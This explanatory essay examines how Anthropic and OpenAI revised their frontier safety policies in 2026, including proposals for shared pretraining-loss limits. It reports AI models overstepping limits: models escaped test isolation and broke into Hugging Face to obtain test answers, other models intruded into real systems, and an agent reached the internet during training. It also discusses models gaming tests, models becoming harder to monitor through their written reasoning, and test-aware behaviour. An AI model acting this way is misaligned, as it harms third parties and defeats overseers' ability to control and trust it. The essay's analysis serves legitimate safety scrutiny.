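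Williams and Freund still see a serious loss in dropping the promise. A pause would have hurt Anthropic, so it would have been a convincing sign that the company considered the danger real, and it might have prompted governments to act. If Anthropic instead acknowledges an unacceptable risk in a report and justifies going ahead, that will not have the same effect. Other companies may also copy the weaker commitments without publishing the new reports. Williams and Freund suggest less demanding promises that Anthropic could still have made unconditionally, such as assigning a minimum number of staff to its safety goals or holding a board vote before it deploys models above a certain capability.

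Chris Painter of METR welcomed the public reports but worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger increases gradually without any single moment that sets off an alarm. Thresholds are meant to create such a moment, but the ASL-3 case shows that a company can become unsure whether its model has crossed one, act on that doubt, and still not alarm anyone outside the company.

### What METR found in the risk reports

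Anthropic now relies on its own assessments, so their quality matters a great deal. METR has reviewed parts of both risk reports, although the policy did not yet require an outside review. In May 2026, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research.

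The second report, published in August, was 186 pages long. In it, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low". On 20 October, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this estimate in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and to its training of the models to behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

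A conclusion that relies on models having limited abilities becomes less reassuring with each new model, and a sudden jump in abilities could overturn it. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists the possibility that abilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale" among the limitations of its assessment.

Anthropic gave METR only the internal report for this review and had the right to veto publication. It did not use the veto or remove anything, and METR made only minor changes after hearing the company's comments. In October, Anthropic began to offer more access. 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that six METR staff had received nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk team, and that Anthropic could not veto publication of their risk analysis.

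Anthropic could still remove confidential details. In the November study of AI research, it cut most of the evidence that METR found most informative, telling METR that the information "could accelerate other AI developers". That is a legitimate concern, since publishing ways to speed up AI research could increase the risk under review. But METR was free to disclose the cuts and how they affected its findings, so readers at least knew that they could not check the conclusions themselves.

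*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, September 2026) argued that METR was not a meaningful check. It had too few staff, it acknowledged that some of them had strong social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic could withdraw any authority it had given METR. METR's published criticisms suggest that those ties have not silenced it. The objection about authority is harder to answer, because METR can tell the public that an assessment is weak but cannot stop Anthropic from releasing a model.

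Even an evaluator with full authority would lack good ways to measure risk. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. A model may score well on a test of behaviour just because it learned to do well on such tests in training.

### The Center for AI Safety's statement

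The criticism reached a much wider public on 18 November 2026, when the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit working on catastrophic risks from AI, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026). The organisers also cited Anthropic's February decision to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. Six days later, their newsletter, *AISN #86*, reported more than 1,000 signatures.

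The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark, and ranged from AI safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster. Because they probably disagree about what a safe company would do, their signatures are better evidence that Anthropic has lost people's trust than that its models have become more dangerous.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had answered much the same complaint a month earlier, in a public reply to the policy advocate Nathan Calvin. Calvin had objected to version 3.0 and the company's heavy spending on faster AI research, among other things. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Amodei defended the new policy as necessary for flexibility. He argued that Anthropic could raise standards across the industry much more effectively if its models were among the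 best. He also listed safety measures that had cost the company money, including its support for California's SB 53, its strict biological safeguards and a delay to its Mythos model.

Mowshowitz accepts that these measures required sacrifices but thinks other considerations forced some of them. They are still evidence that a company can make sacrifices for safety without a rule compelling it. They do not resolve the complaint about self-improving AI, because Anthropic's argument for staying at the frontier applies equally when the frontier is self-improving AI, which Anthropic itself warns about.

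### Were the thresholds or the tests at fault?

In biology, the main problem was that the quick tests had become too easy and the thorough one took too long. If a thorough trial had taken only two weeks, Anthropic could have learned how much its newest model helped a novice before releasing it. Stronger evidence had emerged by October 2026, when Amodei referred to "concerning results" from trials of how much the models help with biology, and to possible attempts to make bioweapons, which Anthropic had detected and blocked.

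Even a perfect trial would have left some ambiguity, because the threshold didn't define "significant" help. If a trial had shown that the model raised novices' success rate from 5% to 12%, Anthropic would still have had to decide whether that was enough. The company could have reduced this ambiguity by choosing a number in advance, such as the 15% success rate in the earlier example.

Defining the thresholds with numbers would not have been enough either. The automated-research threshold is set at a doubling of progress, and Anthropic and METR still could not establish whether the company had reached it. When a threshold is exact, people argue about how accurate the measurement is rather than what the words mean.

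Neither kind of ambiguity made the promise to pause unworkable. Anthropic already had a rule to treat a model as having reached a threshold if tests could not rule it out, and it followed that rule in May 2025. But it lacked a clear finding to show governments and competitors. The promise became a problem because the same rule would have applied at higher thresholds, and Anthropic did not think it could build the safeguards those required. As tests became less able to rule out dangerous abilities, it would have had to pause alone, possibly over a danger that did not exist. Better tests might have delayed that pause or shown that the danger was real, but they would not have enabled Anthropic to build the safeguards or persuaded anyone else to stop.

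### How far has Anthropic moved towards a trade-off?

For known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic still has a threshold policy and promises to maintain safeguards. Above that level, it has mostly moved to the trade-off approach. A threshold now determines what Anthropic must investigate, disclose and work towards, but its leaders decide whether to continue by weighing risks against benefits. Outside the two situations in the appendix, the policy resembles the "threshold policy without the hold" in the earlier example, which worked well when capability rose slowly but gave no protection when it jumped.

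Anthropic can still choose to hold a model back, and in 2026 it slowed down without a threshold requiring it. In July, it disclosed three incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests because a mistake in the test setup gave the models internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Cotra notes that both Anthropic and OpenAI reported slowing their reinforcement learning to improve safety after the year's incidents.

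Anthropic slowed down on its own judgement, since version 3.0 has no threshold for cyberattacks that would have required it to. But it did so after its models had already entered other organisations' systems, as a company would under the reactive trade-off policy. Anthropic could learn this way because the intrusions did limited damage.

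## What happened when an OpenAI model reached the highest threshold?

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause before having to keep it. OpenAI still had a similar promise in August 2026, when tests suggested that its next model, Astra, might have reached the top level for cyberattacks in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, called Critical. A few weeks earlier, other OpenAI models had broken into another company's computer systems during a test, which gave OpenAI a second reason to slow down, one that didn't come from its thresholds.

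### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. The models got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, to get the test answers they guessed it might hold. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. In its first public account, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described the models as "hyperfocused" on the test.

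Hugging Face's security team and AI agents detected and stopped the intrusion. The models had also got into four accounts on other services. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the prototype, which it had never planned to release.

OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that keep customers from using its models for hacking, to measure the models' full ability. It later said those safeguards would have prevented the break-in (Fried, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*). The threshold approach needs tests like this one, but they put a capable model without safeguards in an environment it may be able to leave. The company also has to run them before it knows which threshold the model has reached.

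The lack of monitoring is harder to excuse. Constantin reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped because, according to Pachocki, the company had underestimated the model. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had focused its monitoring on what it considered the riskiest work, such as its main reinforcement learning runs and its staff's use of frontier models, and had not monitored every run in which a model could use tools.

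A company that monitors only the models it expects to be dangerous will miss the ones that turn out to be more dangerous than it expected. Neither approach corrects this mistake, because a company that underestimates a model's ability will also underestimate the risk it weighs against the benefits, and will see no reason to think the model is near a threshold.

OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it watches. Suppose a test uses $1 million of computing power, so monitoring costs another $200,000, and a break-in would cause $50 million of damage. If monitoring would reliably stop the break-in, it is worthwhile when the probability of one is above

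200,000 / 50,000,000 = 0.4%

On these invented figures, slight doubt about its own estimate would have given OpenAI enough reason to monitor the test, even if it still thought a break-in unlikely.

The framework did not clearly require more. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol at High, where the written policy requires safeguards against misuse only before release. The break-in also involved two abilities, carrying out long attacks without human direction and undermining safeguards, that OpenAI had placed in its research categories, which have no thresholds.

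It also looked a lot like one part of the definition of Critical, which covers a model that can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. OpenAI has not rated any of the models involved as Critical. An outsider can't tell why from the definition alone, but OpenAI may not have considered Hugging Face well defended enough, or may not have counted the work of several models as the ability of one.

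### From doubt to release in four weeks

On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that tests over the previous few days had shown significant advances in Astra's coding and hacking. The company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical ability. Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI tightened security around the model, began monitoring all of the model's work as an agent, and paused any internal work with it that did not yet meet the new security requirements. "Given its cyber capabilities, we need a little longer to do this safely," Altman wrote, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026).

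OpenAI's framework has no general rule for doubtful cases, so the company could have waited for firmer evidence. Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said he was proud that the company was "erring on the side of caution" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over 'critical' cyber risk*).

It is less clear whether OpenAI did everything it had promised. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. But version 2 of the framework specified no safeguards for Critical models, and OpenAI had promised to halt further development until it had specified them. The company did not halt all work on Astra. By 18 August, some of the model's training and testing met the new requirements, while a significant number of other tasks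 were still on hold.

OpenAI could argue that it kept the promise, either because a model that only might be at Critical does not count as having reached it, or because the controls it announced on 7 August were the missing specification. Someone who read the policy in 2025 would probably have expected OpenAI to stop completely.

On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI designated Astra as its first Critical model. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that in expert-led tests, the model found previously unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system and built working attacks on them. In the same announcement as the designation, OpenAI judged that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release". It had trained the model to refuse harmful requests more reliably, added monitoring that could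 stop unauthorised actions, and limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. Fadilpašić's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* (2026) reports that Astra was on the market by 4 September.

According to Fried, OpenAI warned that these safeguards might interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security. OpenAI also acknowledged that the limits would prevent some agencies and businesses from using Astra to fix weaknesses in their own systems.

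Only four weeks passed between OpenAI's first announcement and the release. The invented company in Case B needed three months to build its safeguards after a jump. OpenAI may have been faster because the break-in had already forced it to strengthen its research security, so some of the work was under way before it knew that Astra would need it. It may also have been faster because it decided what Critical required when it already had a model it wanted to sell, which gave it a reason to choose requirements it could meet quickly.

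One of Astra's safeguards had also weakened. InfoQ reports that, according to the model's system card (OpenAI's published account of its tests), Astra had become substantially harder to monitor through its written reasoning. The monitors that OpenAI announced on 7 August read that reasoning. By 18 August, OpenAI was also using detectors that inspect a model's internal activity, which makes the monitoring less dependent on what the model writes.

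### The second pause

Less than three weeks after OpenAI approved Astra for release, another model got around its isolation. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), an AI agent in training gained limited internet access on 20 September and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitors detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later, but the work continued for about two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it. The company then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it looked for the cause and added two independent layers of blocking.

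Monitoring worked much better than in July, but the response was slow. In August, OpenAI had said it expected staff to pause the activity if they could not show within 30 minutes that one of its most serious alerts was false. If the September alert was in that class, the response took about five times as long as that.

OpenAI now has a central system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. This would have helped in September only if staff had decided to stop the work but could not do so quickly. The work now also stops automatically if the monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, which should help more. Like a capability threshold, this rule sets the trigger and the response in advance, but the trigger is something the model does, so nobody has to estimate the model's ability correctly beforehand.

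OpenAI also rebuilt its training environments to work offline, as it explained in October in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. When it had its strongest models attack the new defences, they found new paths to the internet.

### Safety cases and staged reviews

During the September pause, OpenAI published its first guidelines for safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. The aviation and nuclear power industries already use them. OpenAI described safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity.

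On 18 November, OpenAI described how it manages a model in three stages. 日本時事新聞 summarises them:

| Stage | Who uses the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, in isolated environments | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Staff, in their ordinary work | Training the model to behave as intended, automated filters and monitoring |
| External deployment | The public | The same training and filters, plus investigations after the fact |

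Before a model moves to the next stage, it must pass a safety review that covers both the model and its safeguards. If the evidence is not good enough, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the model. The company considers the move to internal deployment a major change in risk, because the model can then reach the internet, staff messages and OpenAI's source code.

These reviews partly address the mistake OpenAI made in July. A model has to pass one whenever it is about to gain wider access, even if the company thinks its abilities are modest. But the Hugging Face break-in happened at the research stage, before such a review would have taken place. At that stage, OpenAI relies on isolation and on monitoring everything its frontier models do.

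OpenAI does not seem to have published the new framework by early December 2026. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. On 28 September, OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify its safety-case practices, and its November document explains those practices without replacing the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI (2026) published the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document, in May, before the break-in. Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework therefore appears to remain the written policy, although OpenAI's current practices go well beyond it.

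### What did the threshold change?

OpenAI's precautions in 2026 had different causes:

| Precaution | Date | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping research runs in which frontier models could run code or use tools with internet access | July | The break-in |
| Pausing Astra work that did not meet stricter security requirements, and monitoring all Astra's work as an agent | 7 August | The threshold |
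| Monitoring all reinforcement learning and tests with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol | Announced 18 August | The break-in |
| Pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models intended for release, and putting the largest planned run on hold | Announced 18 August | Both, together with rapid progress in OpenAI's research |
| Limiting access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities | 1 September | The threshold |
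| Pausing training and evaluation of the most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | The second escape |
| Developing safety cases and staged reviews | September to November | Mainly the incidents |

The written policy required OpenAI to protect Astra during development and to have sufficient safeguards before release, but let the company decide what form those safeguards took. It did not require OpenAI to pause training other models. In August, OpenAI acknowledged that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework".

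Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused any part of AI development over safety. Altman's explanation for the pause was much closer to the trade-off approach than to capability thresholds. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI had always said it would act "if we felt that model capabilities were outstripping the pace of safety and alignment". That promise sets no fixed threshold, since it depends on what the company's leaders feel.

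The threshold therefore had less effect than the dates suggest, but it led OpenAI to restrict Astra based on a few days of tests, before the model had harmed anyone. The other measures were broader, but most came after a model had already got out. Without the threshold, OpenAI would have had the same worrying test results but no stated reason to act on them. It might have slowed down anyway, particularly so soon after the break-in, and the two influences can't be completely separated.

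### Anthropic restricted a model without a threshold

Anthropic had restricted a model for similar reasons four months earlier. On 7 April 2026, it announced that only selected technology and cybersecurity companies would get access to Claude Mythos Preview, because it feared the model's hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI plans new product for cybersecurity use* (2026) reported that no other AI company had taken this approach with a new model.

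Anthropic's policy at the time had no threshold for cyberattacks, so the decision appears to have been ad hoc. This is good evidence for the trade-off approach, because the company responded to a danger that its thresholds did not cover and imposed much the same restriction that OpenAI later put on Astra's most advanced abilities.

Anthropic could have released its model widely without breaking any rule about cyberattacks. OpenAI, by contrast, had to state publicly that its safeguards were sufficient for a Critical model, and a serious attack using Astra would be evidence against that statement.

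Anthropic's judgement led it to a different conclusion in August. Axios reported its position that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its latest risk report. This may have been right, since the two companies had different models and safeguards. But Anthropic's policy did not specify in advance how strong a model's hacking ability would have to be before the company would need to pause it.

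### Does the framework guarantee any safeguards?

Almost a year before these events, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues argued in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) that version 2 would not force OpenAI to do anything. They classified each relevant clause by whether it demands, requests, encourages or merely allows an action by OpenAI's leaders, and found many requests but no demands.

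Their strongest evidence is about who makes the decisions. The chief executive, or someone he designates, appoints the Safety Advisory Group, provides its resources and may reject its recommendations. He may also decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". The board can reverse his decisions, but Coggins and colleagues doubt that it would be a robust check, partly because it tried and failed to hold him to account in 2023. They also doubt the independence of the board's safety committee because Altman, the chief executive, helped to lead it, although their evidence for this is OpenAI's 2024 announcement of the committee.

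Some of their other arguments are weaker. They read OpenAI's decision to drop the "medium" grade as encouragement to release models with medium abilities, but it is better described as permission. They also stress that the framework is materially "nothing more than a PDF file", but so are many binding contracts, and the framework's force depends on whether anyone can enforce it. California can now fine a large developer for not following the framework it publishes under SB 53, but a maximum of $1 million per violation is unlikely to worry OpenAI much if complying would delay its most important product.

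Coggins and colleagues claimed that OpenAI could ignore its framework, not that it would, so the company's caution over Astra does not refute their paper. The events support the paper on several points. OpenAI stopped only part of its work on Astra, decided what Critical required after it had built the model, and announced a rewrite of the framework soon after the top threshold first became relevant. Ten months before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the researchers had also noted that the company promised only to research models going "rogue", not to test for this systematically.

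The events do count against the broader conclusion that a framework without guarantees makes no difference. OpenAI began restricting Astra before it knew the model had reached Critical. It also named the threshold publicly, which made it awkward to release Astra without addressing the danger. OpenAI reported that its new security requirements had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

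Astra was also a fairly easy case, because the break-in had just given OpenAI's leaders their own reasons to be careful. A harder test would come if the advisory group recommended a long delay for a model that had harmed nobody, while a competitor was about to release an equally capable one. The chief executive could then reject the recommendation without breaking the framework's rules, and only the board could overrule him.

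## Could companies share limits based on one continuous measure?

A company that fears losing ground to a competitor during a long delay would find it easier to wait if the competitor had to wait too. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that all the leading AI companies share limits based partly on pretraining loss, a single number that falls as a model gets better at predicting text. Twelve days later, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied that loss is an excellent research tool but has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

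### How loss works

In pretraining, a model learns to predict each token, which is a word or part of a word, from the tokens before it. Loss measures how badly it does this on text it has not seen. If the model gives the tokens that actually come next the probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, then

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

Suppose a model gives four tokens the probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.4. The logarithms add up to −3.22, so the loss is 3.22/4 ≈ 0.80. A better model that gives the second token a probability of 0.5, and the others the same probabilities as before, has a loss of 0.63.

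Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. For the first model it is about 2.2, which means the model's uncertainty is equivalent to a choice between 2.2 equally likely tokens. Loss and perplexity always put models in the same order, so a limit on one is also a limit on the other. OpenAI reports "log-perplexity", which is another name for loss.

*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) points out that a lower loss does not always mean fewer mistakes, because loss also depends on the model's confidence. Suppose one model guesses nine out of ten tokens correctly, giving each a probability of 0.9, but gives the correct tenth token a probability of only 0.001. Its average loss is 0.79. A second model guesses eight correctly, giving each a probability of 0.7, and gives the correct token a probability of 0.2 in the other two cases. Its average loss is only 0.61, although it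 is wrong twice as often.

### A limit without a list of dangers

Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most AI techniques harness intelligence that a model gains through a much simpler process, training to predict a very large body of text. He therefore sees better prediction as the key to progress in AI generally. He acknowledges that publishing OpenAI's figures would help its competitors, but considers the need for shared safety measures more urgent.

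*OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that new skills came with each fall in loss, first fluent conversation, later expert-level cybersecurity, and most recently results on open problems in mathematics. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists the main values, and *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026) adds the figure for OpenAI's unreleased model.

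| OpenAI's log-perplexity | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|
| About 0.99 | GPT-3.5 |
| About 0.91 | GPT-4 |
| About 0.76 | The first groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.73 | An unreleased model of November 2026 |
| About 0.68 to 0.70 | Further transformative abilities, which he expects but can't name |

*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, a LessWrong post (Davidmanheim, 2026), quotes the central passage of Pachocki's proposal. He wants developers to commit to common limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and not to cross them until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone, such as a successor to the tools that monitor a model's written reasoning. He also wants companies to agree, by the time anyone first uses such models, on how to evaluate them and how to look for flaws in their safety cases.

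A limit on loss is a threshold policy with a promise to hold back, and Anthropic removed that promise from its own policy in February. But unlike OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a limit on loss doesn't need a list of dangerous abilities or a test for each. Pachocki wrote about the abilities he expects next that "we may not be testing for them today". In Case C, the company released a dangerous model because nobody had listed the ability that made it dangerous. A limit on loss could have stopped that model if the ability came from better pretraining, but not if it came from later training.

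Loss also gives a company earlier warning of a jump. The company can measure loss repeatedly during a training run, before reinforcement learning begins, and stop the run when loss reaches the limit. In Case B, by contrast, the company found out about the jump from a finished model. Abilities can still appear abruptly while loss falls smoothly, as Du and colleagues found with exam questions, so a loss limit protects a company only if it sets the limit early enough.

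Companies may not have much time to set a shared limit. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted a trend to the loss of OpenAI's released models. It fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. If OpenAI continued at the recent rate from its November model, its loss would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in four. At the earlier rate, reaching those levels would have taken between one and a half and two and a half years.

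### What OpenAI left open

Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* and proposed two principles. The first is that companies should agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and loosen those limits as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow. The second is that a company should have to show that it has sufficient safeguards before it passes each successive threshold.

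Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they called perplexity OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ" and wanted the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. They did not say where that limit should be, who would check that companies complied, or what would happen to a company that did not.

*People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026), a short commentary, dismissed all this as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That fairly describes the position in early December, since the essay does not yet bind anyone to a number. But it is too harsh on the idea itself, because a company would need its competitors' agreement to loosen a shared limit, whereas it can quietly loosen its own.

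A more basic difficulty is that the first principle depends on how AI compares with people, which loss doesn't measure. OpenAI's scale doesn't show where a model matches a human expert, let alone a point safely beyond that. Somebody would have to decide what loss corresponds to a given degree of superiority, a judgement Altman and Brockman leave to society.

### Equal loss, unequal ability

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed Pachocki's essay and published Anthropic's loss figures in return. He agreed that companies must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. His main objection was that loss does not measure what a model learns from reinforcement learning, the second stage of training.

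He compared loss with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, and 机器之心 report the figures:

| Model | Pretraining loss, on its company's own scale | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
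| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

GPT-4o and o3 are 22 points apart, though their losses are almost the same. Epoch AI, which publishes the original index, found that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models. At that pace, the gap equals more than a year and a half of progress. Epoch's scores for o1 and o3, about 143 and 147, are close to Anthropic's.

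A limit of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let o3 through, although o3 scored 12 points higher. According to Faisal, Kaplan concluded that loss usually indicates a model's minimum capability, not its maximum. A safety limit requires the maximum, because a company has to know that a model on the permitted side of the limit is not too capable.

Zvi Mowshowitz described another case in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026). OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. He inferred that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later training and the move to reasoning models. If companies had agreed in 2023 to stop just beyond GPT-4's loss, the limit would have done almost nothing to slow them until 2026.

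Pachocki has a partial answer to Kaplan's examples, because he proposed limits based on perplexity "and other measurements". The examples rule out a limit on loss alone, which Pachocki did not propose, but leave open whether loss should be one of several measures. Loss was still a better guide in 2026 than in the years before, because OpenAI's pretraining had started to improve quickly again.

### A number that is cheap to make worse

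A limit on loss would give companies a reason to make their models look worse, whereas they usually try to make them look good on benchmarks. Kaplan listed ways to do this, according to 机器之心. A company could change how it reduces the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the model) at the end of pretraining, train the model partly on some other objective, or let the format of the test text differ from the format the model was trained on. Each of these could raise the measured loss without making the model weaker after reinforcement learning.

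A company would lose almost nothing by making a model's pretraining loss higher, because customers don't pay for a low pretraining loss. It would lose more by making the finished model score badly on an index of abilities, because it would have to sell a worse product, or lie about its results and risk an auditor finding out.

Zach Stein-Perlman made the same complaint in a comment on Manheim's post. Manheim replied that loss is harder to game than most plausible alternatives, though he agreed that a company could easily sabotage its score on a particular dataset if it tried. Outside evaluators with access to the weights might catch some of this by giving the model a little more ordinary pretraining. If its loss dropped quickly, the original figure was probably too high. Researchers use the same remedy against models that hide their abilities in tests, but it would work only if the evaluators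 tested the model that the company was really using.

### Would companies train models in riskier ways?

Kaplan also worried about companies that obey the limit honestly. If they can't improve pretraining, they will put more effort into reinforcement learning, perhaps by training a small pretrained model much harder. They might even move ordinary text prediction into the stage after pretraining, where the limit would not count it.

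He thinks this would be more dangerous. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated tasks where a model earns rewards. A mistake in even one can teach a model to chase the score at the expense of what people want. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) reports Anthropic's evidence that flawed environments contributed to some of its recent incidents.

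For further evidence, Kaplan gave the results of an automated audit of four models that went through the same later training. Lower scores mean less misaligned behaviour:

| Model, from the weakest pretraining to the strongest | Misalignment score |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

The trend fits his view that better pretraining helps a model generalise from its safety training. But Kaplan acknowledged that Fable 5.2 was also the model most aware of being tested, so it may have behaved well because it recognised the audit. Results from four models at one company aren't enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

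Pachocki's worry about models that work without writing down their reasoning supports the opposite conclusion. Kaplan conceded that OpenAI's models could do more tasks without written reasoning as their loss fell, and that Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning on request. He expects monitors to improve along with the models they watch. Their intelligence may improve in this way, but even a more intelligent monitor can't read reasoning that a model doesn't write down.

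Neither company has the evidence to settle this. According to Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), discussion of how reinforcement learning changes models' traits relies mostly on qualitative arguments. The paper offers a way to measure the pressures involved. Until such measurements exist, a company that limits only one stage of training is assuming that the other stage is safer.

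### Why the companies' figures are not comparable

Claude 1, from March 2023, had a loss of 0.313 on Anthropic's scale. If companies had agreed to stop at 0.70, each on its own scale, Anthropic would have broken the agreement with its first model and OpenAI would still be within it, even though Claude 1 was obviously not ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. The two companies measure loss on different text and in different units, so Kaplan compared only the shapes of their curves.

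One reason for the difference is that companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models both give the word "unbelievable" a probability of 1/8. The first treats it as a single token, so its loss per token is ln 8 ≈ 2.08. The second splits it into three tokens and gives each a probability of 1/2 (½ × ½ × ½ = 1/8), so its average loss per token is only ln 2 ≈ 0.69, even though its prediction is equally good.

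David Manheim explained that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a naive comparison would put Anthropic's models much closer to any fixed limit. Several OpenAI employees quickly replied that they had not made a specific proposal and that adjusting for the difference was not hard. They are right about the adjustment, because the models in his example come out equal if both companies divide total loss by the number of characters. Manheim still thought it wrong to leave competitors to explain why a supposedly common rule had to be adjusted to be fair to them.

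The choice of text is harder to fix. OpenAI used code from its own codebase, which its competitors can't see and its own models may predict unusually well. A shared limit would need text that no company had trained on, probably held by an outside body. Companies would disagree about what to include, because a company whose models are best at code would appear more advanced on code than on novels.

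Even OpenAI's own curve may be slightly inconsistent. GPT-4o divides text into tokens differently from GPT-4, and Mowshowitz notes a concern that the published figures do not correct for this. He also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspected the curve's shape was an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, though OpenAI acknowledges it had little held-out data. If Ord is right, the window Pachocki described could be much further off than the recent trend suggests.

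### Does it matter that nobody predicted the abilities?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, wrote in response to OpenAI's graph that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

Loss is an average, and very different improvements can change it by the same amount. Suppose one token in a hundred requires real expertise, and a model raises the probability it gives to those tokens from 0.01 to 0.5. Its loss falls by

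0.01 × ln(0.5/0.01) ≈ 0.039

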